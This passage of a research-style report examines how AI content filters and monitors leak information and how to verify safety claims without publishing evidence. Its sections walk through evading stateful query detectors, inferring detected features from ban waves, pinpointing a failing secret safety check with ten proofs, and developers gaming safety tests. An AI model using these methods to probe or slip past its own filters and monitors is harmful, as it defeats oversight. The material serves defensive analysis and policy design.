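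AI developers return more than this, partly because other companies' software has to handle the result. Anthropic's documentation for the Claude 4 models, released in 2025, describes a "refusal" code that marks a reply interrupted by a classifier. An application can use the code to tell an interrupted reply from a finished one, although the code came with no reason. Google's documentation for Gemini described a four-step rating for each of several kinds of harm. These ratings help customers adjust their settings, but each can reveal up to two bits of information.

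### Detecting the search

An operator can also look for suspicious sequences of similar queries instead of judging each input alone. The detector proposed in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) turns each image into a list of 256 numbers, with similar lists for images that look alike. It measures the average distance from a new image's list to the 50 closest lists from the same account's earlier queries. If that distance is too small, the operator bans the account.

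On CIFAR-10, the Boundary Attack set off the detector 288 times on average before it found one adversarial example. Chen and colleagues' best evasion attack set it off 97 times, so an attacker would need about 97 accounts if each detection led to a ban. Their threshold would flag 0.1% of ordinary images, which may still be too many for a system that bans people. If these errors were independent, an honest user who sent 1,000 images would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm.

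Opening new accounts doesn't help an attacker evade Blacklight, because it checks the queries from all accounts together. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) reports that the system detected most attacks within two to six queries and reduced their success to zero. However, its shared record can expose other users' queries, as described earlier.

The rejections also reveal how the detector works. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, first sent altered copies of an image to learn how different two queries had to be for the detector to accept both. They then ran known attacks with steps just large enough to pass. They tested this on Blacklight and two other defences that reject queries. For every combination of defence and dataset, at least one attack succeeded on 99% or more of the images, although some other attacks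 did much worse. At commercial prices, the extra queries cost from under $1 to about $18 per image.

When Feng and colleagues made Blacklight stricter by raising its threshold, false alarms increased from 0.2% to 0.9% of ordinary images, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Newer attacks needed as few as two or three accounts against Chen and colleagues' detector, which bans accounts. Feng and colleagues also considered answering suspicious queries with random labels to hide the detection. But a random label is often wrong, so an attacker could get a wrong answer by sending the same unaltered image twice.

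*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports that Blacklight still detected at least 95% of runs by rival verdict-only attacks. Adding random noise to its queries let the paper's new attack escape detection, so noise can help attackers as well as defenders.

In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) try to reduce false alarms by adding a second check, which looks for a pattern in the scores. An attacker leaves this pattern by choosing each query in response to the filter's last answer. Stills from a security camera also look alike, but nobody chooses them this way. The method detected all the attack sequences in the main tests and wrongly flagged at most 6% of honest ones, compared with 42% for an earlier detector.

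Even a 6% false-positive rate would be too high for automatic bans. If one sequence in 1,000 were an attack, 100,000 sequences would include 100 attacks and produce about 6,000 false alarms, so around 98% of flagged sequences would come from innocent users. A detector like this is better suited to selecting accounts for human review.

### Delayed bans

An attacker who is banned immediately can infer that something they just did set off the detector. Online game companies therefore often ban cheats in waves, weeks after detecting them, so that the makers of cheating software can't easily tell which feature was detected. In the meantime, honest players have to put up with the cheating.

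Chen and colleagues calculated the effect for their detector. If an account can make up to 2²⁰ (about a million) queries, an immediate ban can come after any of them and so reveal up to 20 bits. If the operator waits until the number of queries reaches the next power of two, a ban can come at only 21 points and reveals at most 4.4 bits. But the attacker may then get twice as many queries from each account and so need only half as many accounts. A shorter delay, which allows at most 10% more queries, limits the leak to 6.7 bits.

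Ban waves are less effective against an attacker who can plan ahead. Suppose a cheat has 1,023 features and the game detects exactly one. The cheat's maker can give each feature a different ten-digit binary number and open ten accounts, one for each digit position. Each account uses only the features with a 1 in its position. After the next wave, the banned accounts show where the detected feature's number has a 1, and the surviving accounts show where it has a 0. The maker can therefore identify the feature after a single wave and lose at most ten accounts.

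Delay also works better for punishments than for filtering, because an operator can postpone a ban but can't postpone blocking a dangerous message without letting it through.

### Rate limits and identity checks

A limit of 100 queries a day per account stretches an attack of 10,000 queries to 100 days. That may be long enough for the operator to retrain the filter and make the early answers useless. But someone with 100 accounts can finish in a day, so the limit works only if opening many accounts is hard. Chen and colleagues suggest requiring a phone number, a credit card or a fee. Li and colleagues assume that determined attackers will get many accounts anyway.

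Limits work better when combined with detection. Chen and colleagues considered an attacker who knows exactly when their detector is about to react and wants to avoid every ban. If the detector remembers queries for 100 hours, waiting for it to forget them 97 times takes more than a year. If it instead remembers the last 10,000 queries, the attacker can push out the suspicious ones by submitting unrelated images, but this raises the cost of one adversarial example from about $20 to $1,500.

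Most people never need thousands of queries, so they would hardly notice a generous limit. Identity checks affect them more, because such checks exclude anyone without the right documents or payment card and may deter someone who wants to ask anonymously about an illness or an abusive partner. An operator can reduce this harm by allowing a modest number of anonymous queries and checking the identity only of those who want more.

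### The duty to give reasons

A wrongly blocked user needs some of the information that these defences hide. The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires services that host users' content to give reasons when they remove it, demote it, or suspend the user's account. They must identify the law or rule involved, the facts they relied on, and any use of automated tools. The explanation must be specific enough for the user to challenge the decision. Larger platforms must also handle complaints, and can't let software alone decide them.

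The Act generally bars a platform from hiding someone's posts without telling them, even if silence would keep an attacker from noticing the filter. It makes an exception for deceptive, high-volume commercial content, so a platform doesn't have to give every spammer its reasons. It also allows some delay, because the duty to inform a user begins when the restriction takes effect rather than when the platform first becomes suspicious. But if the platform waits and bans the user in a later wave, it must still tell them the facts behind the ban, which may identify the behaviour it detected.

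The conflict is smaller for ordinary filters. The Act doesn't require a platform to disclose a score, a threshold or the pixels that mattered most. Naming which of eight rules an image broke reveals at most three bits beyond the removal itself, while a score with three decimal places can reveal almost ten. Someone whose medical photo was mistaken for pornography mainly needs to know which photo the platform removed and under which rule, and an attacker who submitted a forbidden image on purpose already knows both.

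Verdicts from stateful detection are harder to explain safely. A researcher whose camera stills resemble an attack can't defend them without knowing that similarity was the problem, but an attacker given the same explanation would know to make the next queries less alike. The platform could give everyone the general reason and show the detailed evidence only to the employee who handles the appeal. That employee can ask where the images came from without revealing how similar they were or what the threshold is.

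The Act was written for content that users post, and whether it covers a chatbot's refusal to answer is much less clear. An AI developer may therefore have more freedom to keep its immediate replies uniform and give fuller reasons only on appeal. Having a person review each appeal would slow down an attacker who needs thousands of answers, but would have little effect on honest users, who rarely need more than a few explanations.

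## Proving a safety claim without publishing the evidence

A user who appeals a filter's decision has to trust the employee who sees the evidence, just as METR's readers had to trust METR. Cryptography and special hardware can replace some of this trust. They let a developer, an auditor or a screening service convince outsiders of a particular fact about secret data without revealing it. The table lists four such tools, starting with the one that proves least.

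| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | What outsiders must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | A secret document | A short fingerprint now, and the document later | The hash function, and an independent record of the date |
| Secure enclave | A hidden model, hidden questions and an agreed test program | A signed score | The chip maker, the building's security and the program |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A hidden model and questions that the developer can see | A score and a proof | The mathematics and the checking software |
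| Private matching | One party's secret item and another's secret list | Match or no match | That the servers don't collude, and that the list is sound |

### Hash commitments

A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string called its hash. The same document always gives the same hash, changing a single letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown document from its hash. An auditor could publish the hash of a full report alongside the redacted version. If Congress later obtained the full text, anyone could check that it was the auditor's original.

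SHA3-512 produces a 512-bit hash. A cheat would need about 2⁵¹² attempts to find a different document with the same hash as the committed one. A cheat who prepared both versions before committing could look for any matching pair, which would still take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

Anthropic's models find flaws in open-source software. Describing an unpatched flaw would help attackers, so the company publishes a SHA-3-512 hash of each finding on its vulnerability disclosure dashboard, which held 7,349 hashes on 2 November 2026. By then, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of those flaws.

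Each entry starts as a hash and a date. Once Anthropic has reported the flaw to the software's maintainers, it adds the discovery date and severity ratings. Anthropic names the project and the type of bug only when the disclosure period ends, and readers can then check the published details against the hash. Until then, attackers can see how many serious flaws are waiting for a patch but not where they are. For example, nine entries dated 31 October each show little more than a "high" severity rating from both Claude and an outside security firm.

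The dates are weaker evidence than the hashes. Anthropic takes the dates from its own records and warns that a date can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. Anyone who wants to prove when the company knew of a flaw needs an independently dated copy of the ledger.

A cheat can also commit to many claims and reveal only the convenient one. Someone who publishes hashes of ten forecasts can later reveal whichever came true. Anthropic's ledger makes this harder, because a withdrawn entry keeps its hash and date and is labeled as withdrawn.

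A plain hash also fails to hide anything that people can guess. If a developer publishes the hash of either "pass" or "fail", a reader can hash both words and see which one matches. The developer can prevent this by publishing H(r‖m), the hash of a long random number r followed by the message m, and keeping r secret until the message comes out. Anthropic doesn't say on the dashboard whether it adds a random number. Leaving it out probably matters little for a detailed bug report, because nobody could guess the exact wording.

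One hash can cover many documents. An auditor could hash each of 1,024 passages together with its own random number, then hash the results in pairs until one hash is left. To reveal a single passage later, the auditor publishes it with its random number and ten of the intermediate hashes, and the other 1,023 stay secret. A company could restore redacted text this way as each reason for secrecy expires.

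### Secure enclaves

A hash shows that nobody has altered a document, but the test score in it may still be invented. A secure enclave is a sealed area of a processor whose memory even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read, and it can show that a particular program produced the score. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl et al., 2025) proposes running safety tests in enclaves when the developer and the auditor don't trust each other.

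The developer and the auditor first agree on a test program, and both read its code. The enclave loads the program, and the chip signs a hash of it with a key that the manufacturer built in. Each side checks the signature before sending the enclave the key to its own encrypted data. The developer's data is the model's weights, and the auditor's is the questions. The enclave runs the test and releases the score, signed together with hashes of the program, the model and the questions.

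The developer never sees the questions and the auditor never sees the weights, so evaluators would no longer have to send secret questions to a developer's servers. But both sides have to check what the program outputs. If it returned the model's full answers, the developer could work out many of the questions. If it returned very precise scores for chosen batches, the developer might recover the answer key, as Whitehill did on Kaggle.

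Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that their method still depends on trusted hardware providers. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Nvidia's white paper on secure computing with its H100 chip excludes "Sophisticated Physical attacks" from the guarantee. That exclusion matters more for an audit than for ordinary cloud computing, because a cloud customer mostly worries about strangers, while an auditor may need protection from the developer, who often controls the building where the chips are. The audit would be more convincing in a data centre that neither side runs.

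### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics rather than trust in a chip maker. The developer publishes a commitment to a model's weights, runs the model, and produces a proof that those weights gave a certain output. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

Checking can be much cheaper than repeating the work. A language model spends most of its time multiplying large grids of numbers. Suppose a developer claims that A times B equals C, where each grid has n rows and n columns. Repeating the multiplication in the usual way takes n³ steps. A checker can instead pick a random list of numbers r and test whether

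A(Br) = Cr

This check takes 3n² steps. With n = 5,000, that is 75 million instead of 125 billion. If the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime p, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p. Practical systems use more elaborate versions of this check. The developer commits to the numbers first, and a hash of the commitment determines the random choices, so the developer can't pick convenient ones. Random masking disguises the values that the checker sees.

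*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) showed how a developer could use such proofs to demonstrate that a model with private weights had reached a stated level of accuracy or fairness on public test data. Its largest examples were small transformers, the type of network behind language models. A dishonest developer could still test one model and serve another, so the method also lets users challenge a provider to prove that a live answer came from the tested weights.

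Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) presented FlashProve, built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. It works on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. An earlier open-source system, VerInf, had produced a proof for the same model. The table compares the two systems. VerInf's figures come from 智东西's *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026), and FlashProve's come from Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

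| | VerInf | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware for proving | One DGX Spark, a desktop machine | One H100, a data-centre chip |
| Time to prove about 1,000 tokens | 14.3 hours | About 9 seconds, when proving many requests together |
| Size of the proof | 93.6 GB | 19 MB |
| Time to check it | 17.7 hours on 20 processor cores | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads |

Some of the improvement in proving time comes from the faster chip. FlashProve also takes 39 minutes to commit to the weights, but one commitment covers about 16 million requests.

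Pogorelec reports that generating a proof takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. That is far too much computation for every customer reply but practical for a safety test. At 110 tokens a second, one H100 could prove the answers to 4,000 questions in about ten hours, if each question and answer together total 1,024 tokens. The proofs would fill 75 GB, and one computer could check them in 19 hours.

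To show that customers get the tested model, a provider could prove that a random sample of its live replies came from that model. If it secretly used another model for 5% of replies, 100 random checks would have only a 0.6% chance of missing the substitution. The provider must not know which replies will be checked until after it has sent them.

A more serious obstacle is the limit on length. Razzaq (2026) notes in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that the prototype handles at most 1,024 tokens per request. That is enough for a multiple-choice question but not for long reasoning or tests in which a model works as an agent for hours.

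Proofs can be much faster if they check less of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, 2026) describes proofs that reveal only randomly chosen parts of a computation, which cut proving times from minutes to milliseconds in tests that included Llama-2-7B. A provider that cheats on only a small part of the computation is more likely to escape such a check.

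### What the proof covers

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that FlashProve and similar systems prove a version of the model that uses whole numbers, while providers serve models that use rounded decimals. The two versions can disagree on long texts or when two possible next tokens are almost tied. When they do, an honest provider can't prove the reply it gave. Whether this happens depends on hidden values inside the model, so a missing proof leaks information about those values, much like the refusals in the salary database.

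Song's alternative checks randomly chosen pieces of the original computation and allows for rounding errors. By default, it is guaranteed to catch a cheat only if at least half of the computational work is wrong. In that case, 105 random samples would all miss the problem with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁵. A provider might keep remaking the proof until the samples missed the problem, but even 2⁶⁴ attempts would raise its chance of success only to 2⁻⁴¹. To catch a provider that cheats on a tenth of the work, the checker needs 691 samples, and the full proof takes 6.6 times as much work to produce. Song has produced a complete proof only for small models. The proof for one with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time. Song has not yet finished the argument that the fastest version hides everything it should.

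Software bugs can also undermine a proof whose mathematics is sound. In spring 2026, Google published a zero-knowledge proof that it had designed an unusually efficient quantum circuit for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography. Google kept the circuit secret because criminals could use it once practical quantum computers exist, according to realmscape's *How zero-knowledge proofs make quantum circuits “private”*. Two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits produced a proof that it had a circuit that was better on every measure. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains that the company did this by exploiting bugs in Google's code, without any quantum breakthrough. Google fixed the code, and its own scientific claim still held.

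Anthropic has tried to reduce this risk by writing a second checker in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The Lean checker is slow, but it agreed with the fast one on every test proof. Anthropic still warns that the paper, the formal proof and the working code may not match exactly and that someone has to compare them by hand.

A zero-knowledge proof also can't hide the test questions from the developer, who needs them to run the model and build the proof. An enclave is therefore the better tool for a hidden test set, even though its guarantee is weaker.

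### Private matching

Sometimes two parties each have a secret and need to know only whether the secrets match. Screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences is one example, because customers' orders may be trade secrets and the list of sequences may be an information hazard. SecureDNA, a free screening service, checks companies' orders against such a list without seeing the orders or sharing the list.

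Plain hashes wouldn't be enough. Many dangerous sequences come from published genomes, so anyone who obtained a list of hashes could hash those genomes and see what matched. SecureDNA therefore uses a secret key k, split among several servers so that none of them holds all of it. The company's software cuts an order into short overlapping pieces and converts each piece x into a number H(x). It then disguises this number with a random exponent r before sending it to the key servers:

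H(x) → H(x)ʳ → H(x)ʳᵏ → H(x)ᵏ

The company disguises x using r, the key servers apply their key k, and the company removes r to get H(x)ᵏ. The servers see only the disguised value, so they learn nothing about x. The company then sends H(x)ᵏ to a database that stores H(y)ᵏ for every dangerous sequence y. If H(x)ᵏ equals a stored value, x matches a dangerous sequence. Someone who stole the database couldn't test guesses about its contents without the key servers' help.

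The company has to trust that the key servers don't pool their parts of the key. It also has to trust the people who wrote the list, because it can't check the list for missing threats or harmless sequences included by mistake.

### What a proved verdict still gives away

Results can leak even when the evidence stays perfectly secret. Suppose a model passes all but one of 1,024 secret safety checks, each on a topic a customer can name. For any set of topics the customer chooses, the evaluator will prove whether the model passed all the checks on those topics.

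The customer numbers the topics from 0 to 1,023 in binary, much as the maker of the game cheat numbered its features, and asks about one set for each of the ten digit positions. Each set contains the 512 topics with a 1 in that position. A set fails only if it contains the failing topic. If the ten results are

fail, pass, fail, pass, fail, pass, pass, fail, fail, pass

the customer writes 1 for each failure and 0 for each pass and gets 1010100110, which is 678. Ten proofs have identified the weak topic, although none of them revealed any evidence.

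The customer can write down all ten sets before seeing any result, so a report that gave results for ten overlapping categories could leak the same information by accident. An evaluator can prevent this by fixing a few broad categories in advance and refusing to prove anything else. The evaluator could also add noise to the results with a differential privacy guarantee, and use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it hadn't chosen the noise to favour the developer.

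Private matching has the same weakness, since anyone who can submit unlimited items can learn which of them are on the list. It can also make this probing harder to notice. A filter's operator can look for suspiciously similar queries, but a service that can't see the queries has to rely on limiting how many each customer sends.

A single verdict can reveal a lot. Rivals learned from Google's proof how efficient an attack circuit could be, which gives them a target. Anthropic and OpenAI could in principle have proved their cryptographic discoveries in a similar way, but a proof about a named method would have given outsiders the answer they were trying to infer from the NSA's advice.

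These tools also can't show that a test was worth running. A developer could prove a refusal rate of 98% on easy prompts, on questions that had leaked into the training data, or for whichever of 27 variants happened to score best. It could rule out picking the best variant by committing to all of them before testing and proving every score. But outsiders would still need someone independent to read the questions and judge whether the evaluators had tried hard enough to make the model fail.

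A proof about a model also does not cover the filters around it. Song leaves separate classifiers out of the first version of FlashProve-Next, so a customer could confirm which model wrote a reply without learning whether the safety filter was on.

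## When publication helps defenders more than attackers

Revealing less also hides information from people who could use it to fix a flaw or avoid an unsafe product. Security experts have long argued that this loss usually outweighs the benefit of keeping the information from attackers. But their reasons come from ciphers and ordinary software, and only some apply to AI models and filters.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

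One of the six requirements for military ciphers that the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883 was that the enemy should be able to steal the system "without causing trouble", as Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) recount in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, later restated this as "The enemy knows the system being used." Kerckhoffs's principle now means that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public.

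This works because the key is separate from the rest of the system and easy to replace. If a 128-bit key leaks, its owner can generate another in a fraction of a second, and an attacker learns nothing about the new key from the old one.

A learned filter's verdicts depend on its trained weights, which are both the design and the secret, so there is no separate key to change. If an attacker finds a kind of message that the filter wrongly accepts, the operator can't replace the weights with random ones. Retraining takes far longer than changing a key, and a new filter trained on similar data often makes the same mistakes. Attackers can also learn about the weights through ordinary queries, whereas with a good cipher they can't work out the key however many messages they see.

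Operators of filters therefore keep secrets that a cryptographer would avoid depending on, such as robustness certificates. But Kerckhoffs's principle is about how to design a system and doesn't oblige anyone to publish it. A developer can follow it by letting testers attack a filter with full knowledge of its weights, then deciding whether the failure rate they find is acceptable. Secrecy may lower that rate in practice, but the developer shouldn't rely on secrecy to make it acceptable.

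### Swire's model

Peter Swire, a law professor and former White House privacy official, asked why computer experts reject security through obscurity while soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. According to *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Cybersecurity Wiki's summary of his 2004 article, the answer depends on how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, and the combinations give four cases.

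| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain, such as a street map | Open source, such as the code of a widely used program |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military, such as the position of a minefield | Information sharing, such as banks' warnings to one another about a new fraud |

Swire argued that secrecy works best against a first attack. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), an earlier draft, gives the example of a pit covered with leaves. A trespasser may fall in once, but will then walk around it and may tell others where it is. Attackers can easily probe a firewall or a mass-market program repeatedly, so they soon find the pits. The defender can restore some surprise by digging new pits and filling in old ones between attacks. A hidden camera can keep its secrecy longer,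 because an intruder can pass it many times without learning that it exists.

Each time a filter returns a rejection, the attacker learns something about what it blocks. A monitor that quietly marks accounts for review gives attackers no such feedback, at least until the operator bans someone. Secrecy about how the monitor works should therefore last longer than secrecy about the filter.

Swire also listed three assumptions behind the case for open source: that disclosure hardly helps attackers, that it improves defences, and that it spreads those defences to other people. He thought one or more of them often fails in practice. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) praised the article but called its model "semi-mathematical", because it ranks the factors as high or low without numbers.

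### Shevlane and Dafoe on AI research

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but held back the larger versions, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics used arguments from computer security to reply that attackers could easily build their own model and that defenders needed to study GPT-2. Two master's students at Brown University published a replica to show that withholding it was futile.

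Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether those arguments hold for AI. On the attackers' side, they considered whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by finding it themselves or hearing it from one another, and whether attackers could use it. Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it. Published code also helps less skilled attackers, and published model weights help those who can't afford to train a model.

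The same two questions apply to defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe add three more: how many people will work on a solution after publication, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to spread. In 2003, for example, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was hard to spread because it meant giving up master keys, lock by lock, in buildings all over the world. Some knowledge hardly helps defenders at all, such as a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge, which doesn't help anyone build a better bunker against nuclear attack.

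Shevlane and Dafoe reject a common excuse for publishing, that somebody else will soon publish the same work. If every researcher reasons this way, everything gets published. They want researchers to ask instead which rule the whole field should follow.

### An inequality for one flaw

The main factors in both models fit into a simple inequality. Suppose a flaw stays open for Tₚ weeks if its finder publishes it and Tₛ weeks if the finder keeps it secret. Each period includes the time to make a fix and the time for the fix to spread. Let q be the rate of harm while the flaw is secret, as a fraction of the rate after publication. If most capable attackers would find the flaw anyway, q is close to 1. Publication then leads to less total harm when

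Tₚ < q · Tₛ

Suppose the developer of a hosted AI service would patch a flaw within a week of its publication, but the flaw would survive for 20 weeks if it were kept secret. Suppose also that q is 0.1. Publishing allows at most one week of attacks at the full rate. Secrecy results in 20 weeks of attacks at a tenth of that rate, which is equivalent to two weeks at the full rate, so publishing is better.

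The finder can also warn only the developer. If the developer fixes the flaw in a week, the harm falls to a tenth of a week's worth, far less than under either alternative. But if the developer does nothing, the finder should publish once the expected further delay exceeds Tₚ/q, or ten weeks. Announcing a deadline in advance, such as the 60 days in Transluce's policy, pressures the developer without revealing the flaw.

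Now suppose the flaw is in a model whose weights are already public and whose copies will stay in use for another 100 weeks. The developer can correct its next model but can't reach the old copies, so Tₚ and Tₛ are both 100. As q can't normally exceed 1, publication can't reduce the harm by speeding up a patch. It can help only if it prompts other protections, such as better fraud checks at banks. If these prevent a share b of the harm after publication, the condition becomes

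(1 − b) · Tₚ < q · Tₛ

The other protections would have to prevent more than 90% of the harm if q is 0.1, but only a little over 10% if q is 0.9.

The value of q depends on the kind of flaw. If anyone with the weights can already remove a model's refusals, attackers learn little from news that those refusals are weak, but the news may help a school or hospital choose another model. Attackers can learn more from news that the model can supply a specific dangerous procedure, because few of them may know to ask for it.

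Adding up harm week by week makes sense for spam or fraud, but it is a poor guide to a flaw that could contribute to an epidemic, because a single use might be catastrophic. The finder then has to compare the chance that anyone capable will use the flaw before defences are ready if it is published with the chance if it is withheld.

### Evidence from software

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) examined how publishing a flaw affects how quickly vendors patch it. The study used records from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, and from the security website SecurityFocus. Disclosure made a vendor nearly 2.5 times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Open-source vendors released patches faster than other vendors, and severe flaws were patched faster than less severe ones.

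If the chance of a patch is constant from day to day, multiplying it by 2.5 cuts the average wait to 40% of its former length. Publication then does better than secrecy only if q is above 0.4, meaning that attacks on the secret flaw already occur at more than 40% of the rate that would follow publication.

Users also have to install the patch. Murciano-Goroff, Greenstein and Zhuo found that firms don't hurry to install an update when its publisher discloses that it fixes a severe flaw. Suppose the vendor takes 100 days to write a patch if the flaw is kept secret and 40 days if it is published, and users take another 60 days to install it in either case. Publication then shortens the total only from 160 days to 100, so q would have to exceed 0.625.

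In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) compared how attackers responded to flaws that became public at once and to flaws whose finders first told only the vendor or other security organisations. The data set contained 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms, according to their summary for LSE Business Review. The alerts date from 2006 and 2007, according to a course summary by Bhattacharya, and the researchers matched them with a public database of software flaws.

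Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more firms. It also raised a firm's daily risk of a first attack. But attacks ended sooner, and the total number of attacks was about the same. Mitra and Ransbotham infer from the earlier end that firms protected themselves faster. The effect on attacks was stronger in periods when many flaws became public, perhaps because attackers took advantage of overworked defenders.

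If each attack does the same harm, the two sides of the inequality came out nearly equal. But a firm's first attack may do much more damage than its tenth, and flaws were not assigned to the two groups at random. The alerts also record attempts rather than successful break-ins. Detection systems mostly recognise attacks that somebody has already described, so they may have missed attacks on flaws that were still secret, which would make secrecy look safer than it was.

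Publishing working attack code appears worse for defenders than describing a flaw. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* examined flaws published from 2017 to 2020, using scans of 13 million devices and other assets at nearly 500 organisations. When attack code came out before the patch, attacks began an average of 98 days earlier, and organisations fixed the flaw about ten days more slowly.

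This doesn't contradict Arora and colleagues, because they measured how quickly vendors wrote patches and Cyentia measured how quickly customers dealt with the flaw. The flaws with early attack code may also have been harder to fix. Together, the studies support giving a private warning with a deadline, then publishing a description, and holding back attack code until most users have the patch.

### What doesn't carry over to AI

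The software studies concern flaws that a vendor could fix by changing code. An AI developer can quickly block one bad prompt, but the underlying weakness may remain, and there may be no known way to remove it. Outsiders can often patch open-source software, but they can't retrain a company's private model, so extra scrutiny produces more reports without adding people who can make the repairs.

Many misuses of AI also exploit people's habits rather than flaws in code. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The criminals relied on people's trust in familiar voices, which is usually sensible and very hard to change. A program that detects artificial speech might help, but it would have to monitor private calls and would sometimes flag real callers as fake.

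Publishing a detector can help attackers. Researchers who built Grover, a generator of fake news articles, used a detector to filter out the articles it recognised. The remaining articles were harder to detect, unless the detector had many of them to train on. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They did not include the wider benefits of open science.

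Users of hosted AI services don't have to install updates, unlike users of the software in those studies, so a developer that changes its filter protects everyone at once. But a flaw may affect several companies' models, so Transluce's policy allows it to warn other developers as well as the one whose system it tested.

AI is also changing the software figures. As models get better at finding flaws, attackers become more likely to find a secret one, which raises q and favours disclosure. Goldwasser argues along the same lines about cryptography, saying that adversaries will make similar discoveries anyway. But repairs may not keep up, as Anthropic's backlog of unpatched flaws suggests, and publishing a flaw that nobody has time to fix mostly helps attackers.

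### Gaming published rules

Publication can also change the behaviour of the people it concerns. In *The Algorithm Game* (2018), Bambauer and Zarsky describe how people change their behaviour to get a better result from an automated decision, and how the decision-maker then adjusts the rule. Companies often cite this gaming as a reason to keep their rules secret.

Cofone and Strandburg argue in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019) that effective gaming is possible in fewer cases than companies suggest. The decision has to depend on a feature that people can change easily and that is only loosely connected to what the decision-maker cares about. Suppose a lender notices that people who buy felt pads for their furniture tend to repay their loans. If it publishes a rule that rewards buying them, careless borrowers will buy them too. If the published rule instead rewards paying bills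 on time, many people will start to do so, and some will become better borrowers.

Whether a published rule leads developers to game a test or improve their models depends on what each costs. Suppose passing a safety test is worth 100 to a developer, a model that only looks safe on the test costs 30, and a safer model costs 60. Gaming the test leaves the developer 70 ahead and improving the model only 40, so the developer games the test. If spot checks catch half of those who game the test, and those caught lose the whole benefit, gaming is worth 0.5 × 100 − 30 = 20 on average, and improvement becomes the better choice. The evaluator can publish the standard and announce the checks while keeping the questions secret.

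The same distinction applies to filters. Publishing a rule against explicit images helps users comply, but publishing the pixel patterns that the filter uses to recognise such images mainly helps them evade the filter, because they can change those patterns and leave the image explicit.

### The case for openness

Openness makes searching for flaws easier for everyone. If attackers find two flaws a year and defenders find six, attackers will find the next flaw first about a quarter of the time. If openness doubles both rates, that share stays the same. Supporters of openness therefore need a reason to expect it to attract defenders more strongly than attackers.

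*The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) models good and bad hackers who choose which systems to examine. Good hackers report the flaws they find, and bad ones exploit them. Each hacker's chance of being first depends on skill, and both groups are equally skilled on average. Examining a closed system takes time or carries a legal risk, while examining an open one does neither.

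Secrecy discourages researchers more than it discourages bad hackers, who usually have more to gain. If a closed system costs $10,000 to examine, a researcher who expects a $5,000 reward will stay away, but a bad hacker who expects $50,000 will not. Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers, bad ones are more likely to be first to find a flaw in a closed system than in an open one. The number needn't be large. If many hackers decide independently whether to examine a system, and five do on average, the chance that none do is less than 1%.

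The proof holds only if at least some good hackers can examine an open system with no effort or expense. More importantly for AI, it treats a flaw found by a good hacker as a success because it assumes someone can then fix it, but that assumption fails for a downloaded model.

Park and Park's definition of openness also includes paying for reports and promising not to sue honest researchers. A developer can do both without publishing its filter's weights, and these measures reduce the burden on researchers while doing little for criminals. The selection effect in the model therefore supports bug bounties and legal protection at least as strongly as it supports publication. Transluce's policy gives developers a further incentive to protect researchers, because Transluce may deny advance warning to developers that offer no such legal protection or have a record of retaliating against researchers.

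Hall and colleagues concede that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack, but warn that companies come to rely on the secrecy and neglect the defences behind it. They add that openness lets other developers learn which designs fail, and that people need grounds to trust systems they can't avoid, such as those that make decisions about bail or medical care. These benefits don't depend on a fast patch, so they count even where the inequality favours secrecy. But most of them come from publishing designs, test methods and failure rates, which help attackers much less than working attacks do.

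### The case for secrecy

*Blueprints of Trust* (2025), a proposal for documenting AI systems, recommends that developers publish a system's design, evaluation methods, governance and general hazards. Only trusted recipients would get successful test prompts, filter thresholds and ways to bypass safeguards, much as in the Frontier Model Forum's tiers.

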